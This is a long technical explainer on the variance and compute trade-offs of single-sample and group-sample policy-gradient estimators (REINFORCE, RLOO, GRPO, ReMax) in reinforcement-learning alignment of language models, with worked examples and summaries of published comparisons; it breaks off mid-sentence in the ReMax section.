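# Single-sample Monte Carlo estimation in policy-gradient alignment of language models: compute against variance

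## What is estimated, and what counts as one sample

Policy-gradient methods are reinforcement-learning algorithms used to adjust a language model after its initial training on text, so that it writes responses people prefer or answers a program can confirm as correct. These methods rely on averages over every response the model could write to a prompt. Nobody can compute those averages, so the methods estimate them from a few responses the model did write, often only one. An estimate from random draws is called a Monte Carlo estimate. Each additional draw makes the estimate steadier but takes more computing, because the model has to generate each response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

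### The training loop

Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a round of training roughly as follows. The model being trained, called the policy, writes one or more responses to each prompt in a batch drawn from a dataset. A scorer gives every finished response a number, the reward. An optimiser then changes the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable, and the next round starts from the changed model. With N prompts in the batch and K responses to each, a round uses B = N × K responses.

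The scorer can be a reward model, which is a second network trained on pairs of responses in which human annotators have marked the one they prefer. It can also be a program, whose score is called a verifiable reward. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) uses a verifier for mathematics that extracts the final answer from the model's solution and gives a reward of 1 if it matches the known answer and 0 otherwise. The same algorithms run on both kinds of score, but evidence from one kind may not carry over to the other. Much of the 2025 and 2026 work on small numbers of responses tests mathematics and tool use, without using human preferences.

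### The objective

Developers rarely maximise a reward model's score alone. The reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement, and a policy under enough optimisation pressure drifts towards degenerate or repetitive text that happens to score well. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, a study of training on human preferences, call a penalty against this drift crucial, because without it the model's text loses coherence. The penalty measures the distance from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. Write π(y | x) for the probability that the current model gives to response y on prompt x, π_ref(y | x) for the reference model's probability, and r(x, y) for the reward. The objective is

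J = E( r(x, y) ) − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ),

where E is the average over prompts from the dataset and responses from the current model, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is itself an average over the current model's responses:

KL( π ‖ π_ref ) = E( log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) ).

The penalty is zero when the two models agree and grows as the trained model favours responses that the reference model would seldom write. When rewards are verifiable, the policy has less to exploit, and Lambert notes in *Lecture 3* that practitioners often reduce or drop the penalty.

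The score and the penalty are both averages over the same responses, so one can subtract the penalty from each response's score. Ahmadian and colleagues call the result the KL-shaped reward, R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ), and the objective is the average of R.

When a language model writes from left to right, the probability of a single response is easy to compute, because it is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. But an exact average over responses would need the probability and reward of every possible response, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^5000 responses of 1,000 tokens each. So the expected reward and the KL term can't be computed exactly.

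### The REINFORCE estimator

Training needs the gradient of J, the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises the objective fastest. Ordinary automatic differentiation cannot supply it, because it cannot pass through the act of sampling a response or through a verifier that returns 0 or 1. REINFORCE, the oldest policy-gradient estimator, gets around this with one identity from calculus. For a single prompt, the average reward is a sum over responses, and its gradient is

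∇J = Σ_y R(x, y) · ∇π(y | x).

Nobody can sample from ∇π, since it is not a probability distribution. But the gradient of a logarithm is ∇log π = ∇π / π, so ∇π equals π · ∇log π, and the sum turns into

∇J = Σ_y π(y | x) · R(x, y) · ∇log π(y | x) = E( R(x, y) · ∇log π(y | x) ).

The policy gradient is the average of R(x, y) · ∇log π(y | x) over responses y sampled from the model, so one sampled response gives one estimate of the whole gradient. The estimate does not need a separate factor of π(y | x) because the model already samples probable responses more often. The term ∇log π(y | x) is a sum over the response's tokens, which standard software computes directly.

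The derivation above treats R as a fixed number, but the KL-shaped reward contains log π, so it changes with the policy. Differentiating the reward adds the term −β · E( ∇log π(y | x) ). Shah and colleagues show that this term is zero, so omitting it leaves the estimator unbiased.

Ahmadian and colleagues defend treating the whole response as a single action. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), long the standard algorithm for human-preference training, models each token as a separate action. But the reward model scores only complete responses, so Ahmadian and colleagues see little reason to model partial ones.

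### Bias and variance

The bias of an estimator is the difference between its average value over many repetitions and the true quantity. Its variance is the average squared distance of its values from their own average. REINFORCE has no bias even with one response. Averaging over n independent responses does not change the expected update but divides the variance by n, as *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) explains for a single training problem. For a plain average like this one, using a single response therefore increases the variance without adding bias.

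A toy case shows how noisy a single-sample estimate can be. Suppose a prompt has one right and one wrong answer, and the model has a single parameter that sets the probability p of the right one through the logistic function. Then ∇log π is 1 − p for the right answer and −p for the wrong one, and the true gradient of the success rate is p(1 − p). At p = 0.2, the true gradient is 0.16. A single response yields an estimate of 0.8 one time in five and 0 the rest of the time, so the estimates average 0.16 but neither value is close to it.

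Earlier researchers found REINFORCE too noisy for language, which has an enormous number of possible outputs. Ahmadian and colleagues attribute this to models that started from random or weak parameters. A pretrained model concentrates its probability on a few tokens at each step, so they argue that high variance is much less of a practical concern.

### Baselines

The usual way to reduce the noise is to subtract a reference value b, the baseline, from the reward. The difference R(x, y) − b is called the advantage, and the estimator becomes (R(x, y) − b) · ∇log π(y | x). In the toy case with b = 0.2, the estimate is 0.64 for a right answer and 0.04 for a wrong one. The average is still 0.16, but the variance falls from about 0.10 to about 0.06. Wrong answers, which contributed nothing before, now also move the parameter in the correct direction.

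The average stays put because the subtracted part has an average of zero. If b does not depend on the sampled response, then

E( b · ∇log π(y | x) ) = b · Σ_y ∇π(y | x) = b · ∇( Σ_y π(y | x) ) = b · ∇1 = 0.

The probabilities of all responses add up to one whatever the parameters are, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The same argument, with β in place of b, eliminates the leftover KL term above. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) state in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* that a baseline b may depend on the prompt and on anything independent of the response given the prompt. If b were the response's own reward, which violates this condition, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing.

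Most methods aim for a baseline equal to the prompt value V(x), the expected reward of the current model on that prompt, which for right-or-wrong rewards is its success rate. Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, call this the baseline that minimises variance. Choi and colleagues say "near-optimal", and they are right to be careful. The exact optimum is an average of the reward in which each response counts in proportion to the squared length of its ∇log π, and it equals V(x) only if that squared length is uncorrelated with the reward. In the toy case the two are tightly linked, and at p = 0.8 subtracting the prompt value actually raises the variance, from 0.006 to 0.058. A model with billions of parameters presumably has a much looser link, which makes V(x) a reasonable target. It is still an unknown one, and the common algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate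 it:

- PPO can work with one response per prompt, because it takes its baseline from a critic, a second network that learns to predict the reward and is typically as large as the policy.
- RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) draws K ≥ 2 responses per prompt and scores each against the mean reward of the other K − 1.
- GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) also draws a group of K responses, but it subtracts the mean of the entire group and usually divides by the group's standard deviation.

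The group mean in GRPO includes the reward of the response it is used to judge, which breaks the independence condition. The effect of the mean alone is slight. Lambert shows that reward minus group mean equals (K − 1)/K times the leave-one-out advantage, so with eight responses the update shrinks by an eighth, which a higher learning rate would undo. But dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each prompt counts, because it enlarges the advantages on prompts where nearly all responses are right or nearly all are wrong.

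At K = 1, neither comparison works. RLOO has no other response to average over, and GRPO's group mean is the response's own reward, so subtracting it leaves zero. With one response per prompt, the baseline has to come from another source, such as a critic, a record of earlier results on the same prompt, or the rewards of other prompts in the batch.

### Where the estimators come from

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced REINFORCE for small networks of randomly firing units and proved that the average update follows the gradient of expected reward. His theorem includes a baseline, which must be independent of the unit's output, and he gave a running average of past rewards as an example. He admitted that his analysis offered no basis for choosing between baselines, although people generally believed that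 comparing the reward with a past average helped.

The leave-one-out baseline was used in route planning before it was applied to language models. Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019), in *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!*, trained a network to propose short tours for the travelling salesman problem with 20 stops. They compared sampling several tours per problem, with the others serving as the baseline for each, against sampling a single tour. The single-tour baseline was either a batch baseline or the length of the tour built by always taking the network's most probable next step. Sampling several tours reached the same performance with fewer problems, though not necessarily with less computation. Ahmadian and colleagues credit this paper for the estimator they brought to human-preference training, while the slides for Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2020), *Estimating Gradients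 for Discrete Distributions by Sampling Without Replacement*, trace the baseline to earlier work by Mnih and Rezende (2016).

### Three meanings of "single sample"

"Single-sample" most often means one response per prompt (K = 1). Xu and Ding call this the single-stream setting and treat each prompt-response pair as a self-contained unit of training data. The update still averages over the whole batch. A batch of 256 prompts with K = 1 contains as many responses as a batch of 32 prompts with K = 8, and differs only in how many responses share a prompt.

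In work on the KL penalty, "single-sample" means that the divergence is estimated from one sampled response. The software looks up the log-probabilities of that response's tokens under the trained and reference models and computes the estimate from them, ignoring every other token the model might have written. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) applies the term "single-sample estimators" to k1, k2 and k3, the three usual formulas for this estimate, and warns that a formula can have the correct value on average and still produce the wrong gradient. The term applies whatever the value of K, the number of responses drawn per prompt. Shah and colleagues draw five per prompt in their mathematics experiments, and each response still supplies its own estimate of the penalty from its own tokens.

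The phrase has another meaning for models that do not write from left to right. A masked diffusion model starts from a fully masked text and fills in the tokens over several steps, so the probability of a response is not a simple product of token probabilities. In *LLaDA 1.5*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) replace the log-probability of a response with a lower bound. The bound is an average over a random time, which determines how heavily to mask the response, and over a random choice of which tokens to mask. One sample here means one draw of time and mask for an existing response. Each further draw requires another pass through the model. Zhu and colleagues use eight draws by default, each at its own time with a single mask, and prove that this is the best way to use a fixed number of draws. *LLaDA 1.5* trains on fixed pairs of preferred and rejected responses instead of using a policy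 gradient, but the same noise enters policy-gradient training, where the update also needs log π(y | x). *Improving Reasoning for Diffusion Language Models via Group Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2025) separates the variance due to the time from the variance due to the mask, and attributes most of the total to the time. Left-to-right models do not have this noise, because they compute the probability of a given response exactly.

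## How variance and cost depend on the number of responses per prompt

With the total number of responses fixed, sampling one response per prompt covers more of the dataset, while sampling several per prompt allows baselines to be computed from the batch itself. The choice depends on how much of the noise in an update comes from the responses and how much from the prompts.

### Two sources of variance

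If we ignore the KL penalty, a single response contributes Z = (r(x, y) − b) · ∇log π(y | x) to the update. Z has one entry per model parameter, and its variance here means the sum of its entries' variances.

Z varies partly because responses to the same prompt differ. W is this within-prompt variance, averaged over prompts. Z also varies because prompts differ. The average of Z over all responses to prompt x is ∇V(x), the direction that raises the expected reward on that prompt, and this direction may be quite different for a geometry problem and a programming task. D is the variance of ∇V(x) across prompts. An unbiased baseline affects W but not D, because it does not change ∇V(x).

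Averaging the K responses to one prompt divides W by K. It does nothing to D, since all K responses share the prompt, so the variance of one prompt's average is W/K + D. Averaging over N independently drawn prompts divides this by N. With N = B/K, the variance of the whole update is

(W/K + D) / N = W/B + K · D/B.

The first term depends only on the total number of responses, while the second grows in proportion to K. If W is 1 and D is 0.05, the variance is 1.05/B with one response per prompt and 1.40/B with eight, so sampling eight per prompt would take a third more responses to reach the same variance.

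Choi and colleagues prove this split and show as a corollary that, for a fixed budget and a given baseline b(x), K = 1 minimises the variance in every direction of the parameter space. They also measured higher variance at K = 8 than at K = 1 with the baseline held fixed. However, the corollary applies only when the baseline is given, and baselines differ in how much noise they leave.

### The price of a baseline

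Two assumptions make it possible to put a price on the baseline. The first is that the size of ∇log π(y | x) has nothing to do with the reward, and is about the same on every prompt. The second is that the mean gradient is small beside the noise. Under them, W is proportional to the average squared advantage. Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Variance*, split that average as follows:

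average of (r − b)² = variance of the reward + (b − V(x))².

With right-or-wrong rewards, the variance of the reward on a prompt x is V(x)(1 − V(x)), where V(x) is the success rate. If the baseline estimates V(x) with mean squared error e, the within-prompt noise is 1 + e/E[V(x)(1 − V(x))] times what it would be if V(x) were known exactly.

The leave-one-out baseline is an average of K − 1 rewards, so its mean squared error is E[V(1 − V)]/(K − 1), and the multiplier is K/(K − 1). At K = 2, the baseline is the reward of one other response, which is as noisy as the reward it corrects, so the noise doubles. At K = 4, 8 and 16, the multiplier is 1.33, 1.14 and 1.07. In *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) derive the same dependence on K in a different way. They find that the variance of one prompt's contribution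 is proportional to p(1 − p)/(K − 1), where p is the success rate. The responses in a group share rewards through their baselines, so their contributions are not quite independent, but the added term is of the order of the squared mean gradient, which the second assumption neglects.

In a large batch, the batch-mean baseline has little sampling noise, but it differs from the success rate of most prompts. Its mean squared error is the variance of the success rate across prompts, Var(V), which gives a multiplier of 1 + Var(V)/E[V(1 − V)]. With no baseline, the average squared advantage is the average success rate, E[V], and the multiplier is E[V]/E[V(1 − V)].

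Two invented prompt sets, both with an average success rate of 50%, show how E[V(1 − V)] and Var(V) can vary. In the first, the model solves half the prompts 10% of the time and the other half 90% of the time, so E[V(1 − V)] is 0.09 and Var(V) is 0.16. In the second, success rates are spread evenly from 20% to 80%, so E[V(1 − V)] is 0.22 and Var(V) is 0.03.

| Baseline | Half at 10%, half at 90% | Evenly from 20% to 80% |
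|---|---|---|
| Exact V(x) | 1 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out, K = 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Leave-one-out, K = 4 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Leave-one-out, K = 8 | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| Leave-one-out, K = 16 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| Batch mean, K = 1 | 2.78 | 1.14 |
| None, K = 1 | 5.56 | 2.27 |

On the first set, the batch mean does badly because it is 0.5 for every prompt. A right answer to an easy prompt, which the model gives nine times in ten, gets an advantage of 0.5 instead of the appropriate 0.1, and a wrong answer to a hard prompt gets −0.5 instead of −0.1. These oversized updates cancel on average, so they add no bias, but in any one batch they are mostly noise. On the second set, a single response with the batch mean (1.136 before rounding) performs about as well as a group of eight (1.143).

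### When one response beats a group

Let W₀ be the within-prompt variance with an exact baseline. One response per prompt, with a baseline of mean squared error e, has a lower total variance than a leave-one-out group of K at the same budget if

e / E[V(1 − V)] < 1/(K − 1) + (K − 1) · D/W₀.

The last term is the benefit of covering more prompts. The second assumption implies that D is small, in which case one response per prompt is better than K if its baseline is closer to V(x) than an average of K − 1 rewards would be.

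For the batch mean, one response therefore beats a group of K when K − 1 is less than E[V(1 − V)]/Var(V). This ratio is 7.3 on the evenly spread set, so one response beats any group of up to eight. On the polarised set it is 0.56, so even a pair beats one response. Prompt coverage could still make the single response better there, but D would have to exceed 23% of W₀ for it to beat a group of eight.

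A baseline that follows individual prompts can match a group of eight without being very accurate, because seven right-or-wrong results give only a crude estimate of a success rate. The baseline needs a root-mean-square error below about 18 percentage points on the evenly spread set and 11 on the polarised one.

With leave-one-out, one term rises with group size while the other falls, and the best group size is K = 1 + √(W₀/D). If the noise within prompts (W₀) is a hundred times the disagreement between them (D), the best K is 11. According to Zeng and colleagues, training runs typically use 2, 4 or 8 responses per prompt, and even industrial runs rarely use more than 32.

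Group and batch averages can also be combined. Zeng and colleagues shrink each leave-one-out average towards the average of the other prompts, and shrink it more when the group is small or the prompts are alike. On the polarised set with K = 2, the formulas above give the best blend a multiplier of 1.64 instead of 2. Zeng and colleagues tested the blend on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems, by training a half-billion-parameter model on 64 problems per update and averaging five runs. Batch averages did relatively better with two responses per problem and group averages with eight, as the formulas predict. The blend had the highest accuracy with two, four and eight responses (55.2%, 57.3% and 58.9%), but the best and worst of the six baselines differed by only about two percentage points or less.

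Their measurements of gradient variance fit less well. Across four training runs, the blend had 11%, 17%, 32% and 67% lower variance than leave-one-out. Under the assumptions here, even a perfect baseline can remove only a fraction 1/K of leave-one-out's within-prompt noise, which is half at K = 2, so the 67% reduction must have another source. One possible explanation is that the two methods were by then training different policies, whose gradients need not be equally noisy.

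### What the assumptions leave out

The first assumption is less likely to hold. Nguyen and colleagues make a similar one, that reward and gradient size are uncorrelated. They defend it by arguing that the gradient pools variation over many tokens and a huge number of parameters, and they report a statistical test that supports it. But they average the gradient over the tokens of a response, which removes the most obvious link between gradient size and reward, the response's length. A gradient summed over tokens is larger for a longer response, so if wrong solutions are longer than right ones, perhaps because the model repeats itself, they will have larger gradients. The best baseline then lies somewhat below V(x), so closeness to V(x) is no longer quite the right test of a baseline.

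The formulas also assume the same K for every prompt, which wastes responses. A prompt the model nearly always solves gets as many as one it solves half the time, and a group whose rewards are all equal contributes nothing to a leave-one-out update. *How to Allocate, How to Learn?* (2026) shows that, for a fixed set of prompts, total variance is lowest when each prompt gets responses in proportion to σ, the standard deviation of its gradient estimate. The method approximates σ with p(1 − p), estimated from earlier results on the prompt. If gradient noise is proportional to reward noise, however, σ should be proportional to the square root of p(1 − p). The square root would give a prompt solved 50% of the time 1.7 times as many responses as one solved 10% of the time, while p(1 − p) gives it 2.8 times as many. Nguyen and colleagues instead predict p for each prompt before generating any responses,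 using results from similar prompts, and then solve for the allocation.

The variance split assumes that prompts are independent draws from a very large pool. If one batch covers most of the dataset, the between-prompt term shrinks towards zero, and so does the advantage of K = 1. This hardly matters for batches of a few hundred prompts from a pool of tens of thousands.

All of this concerns the noise in a single update. A steadier gradient is useful, but we don't know how much it improves the trained model.

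### What the responses cost

*IsoCompute Playbook* measures a training run's compute by multiplying the number of prompts per batch, responses per prompt, and updates. It counts responses rather than tokens because nobody can reliably predict how many tokens a model will write during training. Counting tokens afterwards led to similar conclusions about how to allocate compute.

By this measure, K does not affect the resources needed once B is fixed, and this is nearly true for the steps that use the most. The model has to generate B responses, a verifier or reward model has to score them, and the backward pass, which computes ∇log π, has to process their tokens. The resources these steps need depend little on how many responses share a prompt, but the other resource requirements do depend on it.

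**Prompt processing.** Before writing anything, a model reads the prompt and stores intermediate results (the attention cache) that every response to that prompt can reuse. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, give each prompt a one-off cost c_prefill and each response a cost c_decode. A budget C then buys N = C/(c_prefill + K · c_decode) prompts. Putting this N into the variance formula gives

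(c_prefill + K · c_decode) · (W/K + D) / C.

Multiplying out leaves one term that grows with K, c_decode · D · K, and one that shrinks, c_prefill · W/K. They balance at

K = √( (c_prefill / c_decode) · (W / D) ),

or at K = 1 if the root is smaller than that. Tang and colleagues derived the rule for estimating the value of the human-preference objective, not its gradient, but the gradient's variance has the same two parts and the algebra carries over for a fixed baseline. If all responses cost the same and prompts cost nothing to read, K = 1 is best, in agreement with Choi and colleagues.

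The best K depends on the task. Suppose W/D is 100. For a short mathematics question with a long solution, reading the prompt might take a hundredth of the compute needed to write a response, and the rule gives K = 1. If the model reads a long document and returns a one-line verdict, the prompt might take five times as much compute as the response, and the rule gives K = 22. Tang and colleagues also offer a cruder rule, based on worst-case bounds, that doesn't need W and D: K = (c_prefill/c_decode)^(2/3). It would give about 3 for the same document. The difference between 3 and 22 gives a fair idea of how much the choice of K depends on the variance ratio.

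Response lengths vary widely, and a group's baseline can't be computed until its slowest response has finished. In a synchronous system this adds no delay, because each update already waits for the slowest of all B responses in the batch. Asynchronous systems keep generating while they train, so there finished responses are held back until the rest of their group is done. If one response in twenty is very slow, the chance of a long wait is 5% for a single response, 34% for a group of eight and 56% for a group of sixteen. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *LE CRITIQUE*, point out that the delay also makes the data staler. The policy is updated while the group waits, so its responses come from an older model by the time they reach the optimiser. The number of updates in between is called the policy lag. The REINFORCE estimate is unbiased only for responses from the current model,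 so the lag introduces bias unless it is corrected for, and the correction adds noise.

A critic roughly doubles both the memory and the compute used in optimisation, according to Choi and colleagues, whereas averages of rewards take up almost no memory. If generation takes 70% of the time of a run without a critic and optimisation takes 30%, adding a critic makes each update take 30% longer. A critic with perfect predictions would remove the 33% excess noise of leave-one-out at K = 4, which nearly offsets the extra time but not the extra memory. However, covering four times as many prompts would make the critic the better choice if D is appreciable.

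For the same total number of responses, sampling one response per prompt uses K times as many prompts as sampling K. A thousand updates of 256 responses each use 256,000 prompts at K = 1 and 32,000 at K = 8. GURU, the corpus of verifiable problems that Choi and colleagues train on, has 92,000 problems, so the first run would see each problem almost three times and the second would see about a third of them once. Repetition does not necessarily hurt training, but prompts with checked answers take work to produce.

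### Response length

Longer responses take more compute to generate and make the gradient noisier. In *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*, Jang (2026) retracts his podcast claim that variance grows with the square of the response length, so that treating each token as a separate action gives higher variance than treating the whole response as one action.

The whole-response and token-by-token estimators give the same estimate when the only reward arrives at the end. Call the per-token terms of ∇log π(y | x) S₁, S₂, …, S_T. The whole-response estimator multiplies their sum by the reward R. The token-by-token estimator multiplies each S_t by the sum of the rewards from token t onwards, which in this case is always R. The estimators differ only when there are intermediate rewards. The token-by-token estimator then has the lower variance, the opposite of what Jang had said, because it leaves out earlier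 rewards that the current token could not have affected. Intermediate rewards are hard to define well for language, and Jang gives this as the reason laboratories mostly score whole responses.

Response length still affects the variance under either treatment. The variance of R · (S₁ + … + S_T) contains T variances and T(T − 1)/2 covariances between pairs of tokens, or 499,500 pairs for 1,000 tokens. In the worst case, all the covariances are positive and sizeable, and the total grows as T². Each S_t averages to zero given the tokens before it, so without the reward any two of them are uncorrelated. Only the reward, which depends on all the tokens together, can make the terms correlated. If the size of the gradient is unrelated to the reward, the covariances add nothing to the total, and the variance grows in proportion to T. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens would then multiply the variance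 by ten, compared with a hundred in the worst case.

How response length affects the best K depends on where the baseline comes from. Suppose W grows in proportion to length while D, the disagreement between prompts, stays constant. Making responses ten times as long then raises W/D tenfold, and if W₀/D starts at 100, the best leave-one-out group size rises from 11 to about 33. The group grows because longer responses make a good baseline more valuable relative to prompt coverage. Longer responses also increase waiting time, which favors smaller groups. If the baseline comes from elsewhere, length cancels out of the prompt-processing rule, because W/D rises tenfold while c_prefill/c_decode falls tenfold.

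Some implementations divide each response's gradient by its number of tokens, as in the GRPO objective that Nguyen and colleagues analyse. This reduces the noise from long responses, but it gives tokens in short responses more weight than tokens in long ones, and the expected update is no longer the gradient of the average reward.

### What GRPO's normalisation changes

The factor (K − 1)/K between GRPO's mean-centred advantage and the leave-one-out advantage takes one line to derive. If b is the mean of the other K − 1 rewards, the group mean is (r + (K − 1)b)/K, and so

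r − group mean = ((K − 1)/K) · (r − b).

Venkatraman and colleagues call the resulting bias "not too problematic", but the constant factor can make variance comparisons misleading. In the formulas of Nguyen and colleagues, the variance is proportional to (K − 1)/K² with the group mean and 1/(K − 1) with leave-one-out, so at K = 2 the group mean has a quarter of the variance. But it halves the expected update as well as the standard deviation, so the signal-to-noise ratio is the same. Adam, the usual optimiser, divides gradients by their recent size and would mostly undo the difference in scale.

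GRPO usually divides by the group's standard deviation, which differs from prompt to prompt and so changes how much each prompt counts. In a large group with right-or-wrong rewards, the standard deviation is close to √(V(1 − V)), so the expected update for a prompt is about ∇V(x)/√(V(1 − V)). A prompt with a 50% success rate gets a weight of 2, one at 10% or 90% gets 3.3, and one at 1% or 99% gets 10. This update is the gradient of 2 · arcsin(√V), so GRPO in effect maximises the average of that function rather than the average success rate. On this scale, raising a prompt's success rate from 89% to 99% counts for more than twice as much as raising it from 50% to 60%, and so does raising it from 1% to 11%. The extra weight on hard prompts may be welcome, but nearly solved prompts get the same extra weight.

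The effect is weaker in small groups and disappears at K = 2 and K = 3. A group of two with one right and one wrong answer always has a standard deviation of 0.5, and a mixed group of three always has 0.47, so at each size the division multiplies all non-zero advantages by the same number. The objective starts to shift at K = 4. At K = 8, a group with one right answer has a standard deviation of 0.33 and a group with four has 0.5, so the division gives the first group 1.5 times the relative weight. Increasing K under GRPO therefore changes both the noise and the training objective, and a comparison between group sizes mixes the two effects. Zeng and colleagues leave the division out of their main experiments, citing earlier findings that it biases the objective without improving results.

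## Training on human preferences with one response or several

Lower gradient variance is worth the extra compute only if it leads to responses that people like better. In preference training, researchers can check this with a win rate, the share of test prompts on which a judge prefers the trained model's response to a reference response. The judge is usually another language model used in place of human raters. The rewards during training also come from a reward model or a judge, so this evidence concerns preferences rather than verifiable answers.

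### The 2024 comparison

Ahmadian and colleagues compared one-response and several-response methods on two tasks. In the first, Pythia-6.9B, an openly released language model, learned to summarise Reddit posts from TL;DR, a dataset with 93,000 pairs of summaries in which annotators had marked the better one. In the second, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-7B learned to act as chat assistants from 112,000 pairs of responses, labelled in the same way, in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dataset. The policy and the reward model always started from the same fine-tuned copy of the base model.

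REINFORCE drew one response per prompt, and its baseline was the average of all rewards since the start of training. PPO and vanilla policy gradient, a simpler version of PPO, also drew one response, but they treated each token as an action and used a learned baseline. RLOO drew two or four responses. With two, the update makes the better response more probable and the worse one less probable, in proportion to the gap between their rewards. RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning) also drew two or four, but trained the model to imitate only the best of them. DPO (direct preference optimisation) drew none, because it learns from pairs of responses that annotators compared, without a reward model.

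GPT-4 then judged each trained model's responses against those in the dataset. The win rates, in per cent, were:

| Method | Responses per prompt | TL;DR, Pythia | HH, Pythia | HH, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO | 2 | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RAFT | 4 | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 |
| RAFT | 2 | 72.1 | 37.7 | 58.4 |
| REINFORCE | 1 | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 1 | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
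| PPO | 1 | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | none | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

Averaged over the three columns, REINFORCE won 54.6% of comparisons, RLOO with two responses won 61.3%, and RLOO with four won 61.9%. But the runs had equal numbers of updates, so RLOO generated more responses. With 512 prompts per update and 600 updates on TL;DR, REINFORCE generated about 307,000 responses and RLOO with four generated 1.2 million. The table therefore doesn't show whether four responses to one prompt are better than one response to each of four prompts.

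The comparison between two responses and four is cleaner, because the method stays the same. By the leave-one-out formula, going from two to four cuts the within-prompt noise in each prompt's contribution to a third. Yet doubling the number of responses raised the average win rate by only 0.6 points, and on HH with Pythia the win rate fell by 3.9 points. Some of that fall may be chance, since with 1,000 test prompts the difference between two win rates has a standard error of about two points.

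Much of the larger gain, from one response to two, may come from replacing REINFORCE's baseline, which averages rewards over all of training and so lags behind when they are rising. If the mean reward climbs steadily from 2 to 6, the running average at the end is 4, and a typical response gets an advantage of 2 when it should get 0. Ahmadian and colleagues report a reward variance of about 3 for their Llama models. With that variance, a lag of 2 raises the average squared advantage from 3 to 7. RLOO avoids the lag by computing its baseline from the current policy's responses. A one-response method could also avoid it by averaging over only the current batch.

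The poor PPO results probably reflect an unsuccessful run more than a general weakness of critics. On HH with Llama, the PPO model's responses averaged 16.5 tokens, against 47 for REINFORCE and 61 for RLOO with four responses. Responses that short will lose to almost anything when the judge is asked which response is more helpful. Length may also have helped the several-response methods a little, since language-model judges tend to favour longer answers. But length can't fully explain the results, because the DPO model averaged 104 tokens and still did slightly worse than RLOO.

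RLOO beat RAFT at the same K in every column. RAFT generates K responses and trains only on the best one, while RLOO trains on all K, including the bad ones. RLOO with two responses even beat RAFT with four in two of the three columns. RAFT was also more sensitive to the KL penalty. With a larger penalty weight, it got less reward than RLOO and still drifted further from the reference model.

### Does pretraining make the variance harmless?

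Ahmadian and colleagues argue that variance matters less after pretraining because a fine-tuned model usually has only a few likely next tokens, which makes large, destructive updates unlikely. After the first token, their Llama model puts about 60% of its probability on the most likely next token and more than 90% on the top 16, out of a vocabulary of 32,000.

They tested the argument by varying a PPO setting called λ. At λ = 1, PPO uses the reward the response actually received, which is noisy but unbiased. At lower values it relies more on the critic's predictions for partial responses, which are steadier but biased. The reward fell steadily as λ went from 1 to 0.95, 0.5 and 0. They also looked at clipping, PPO's safeguard against updates that change a token's probability too much. Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing it did no harm.

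This is good evidence against accepting bias to reduce variance, but much weaker evidence that variance doesn't matter, because changing λ affects both bias and variance. RLOO reduces variance without adding bias, and it outperformed REINFORCE in every comparison in the same study. A concentrated next-token distribution also doesn't make whole responses predictable. If the most likely token had a 60% chance at each of 50 steps, the chance of sampling it every time would be about one in a hundred billion. Two sampled responses will almost always differ, and their rewards may differ a lot.

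Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) were less optimistic in *ReMax* about plain REINFORCE, which has no baseline and multiplies each gradient by the raw reward. They agreed that language is easier than a game in one respect, because nothing random happens to the text after the model picks a token. But they found that the randomness of the model's own choices becomes a problem at large scale. In one mini-batch, their Llama-2-7B model received rewards from −14.25 to 7.25, and after a full epoch the range was still −8.1 to 7.6.

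Part of this spread may have nothing to do with quality. The usual reward model learns from the difference between its scores for two responses to the same prompt:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋) ),

where σ is the logistic function, y₊ the preferred response and y₋ the rejected one. Adding 10 to every score on one prompt leaves the loss unchanged. Nothing in this training makes a score of 3 on a request for a short story comparable with a score of 3 on a question about a capital city. A baseline that follows the prompt removes such an offset, but an average over other prompts doesn't. What is left of it adds noise but no bias.

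So the two papers are compatible. Starting from a pretrained model makes REINFORCE stable enough for training, particularly with some baseline, and a better baseline still helps.

### ReMax: a greedy response as the baseline

Li and colleagues designed ReMax to get a baseline for each prompt without a critic. For every prompt in the batch:

1. The current model samples a response y in the ordinary way.
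2. The same model writes a second response, ȳ, by greedy decoding, which means always taking the most probable next token.
3. The reward model scores both, and the advantage is r(x, y) − r(x, ȳ).
4. The optimiser multiplies this advantage by ∇log π(y | x) and updates the model. It does not train on ȳ.

If the sampled response scores 2.1 and the greedy one 1.4, the advantage is 0.7 and the update makes the sampled response more probable. If the scores are reversed, the update makes it less probable. Any offset that the reward model adds to all responses to a prompt cancels when the scores are subtracted.

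The baseline adds no bias because greedy decoding is deterministic. Given the prompt and the current parameters, ȳ is always the same text, so its reward can't depend on which y the model sampled. The baseline changes as the parameters change, but the software treats it as a constant in each update, so the subtracted term averages to zero.

Whether it reduces variance is less certain. Li and colleagues analyse a prompt with two possible answers, with positive rewards r₁ > r₂ and probability p of the better one. Compared with no baseline, the greedy baseline lowers the variance if

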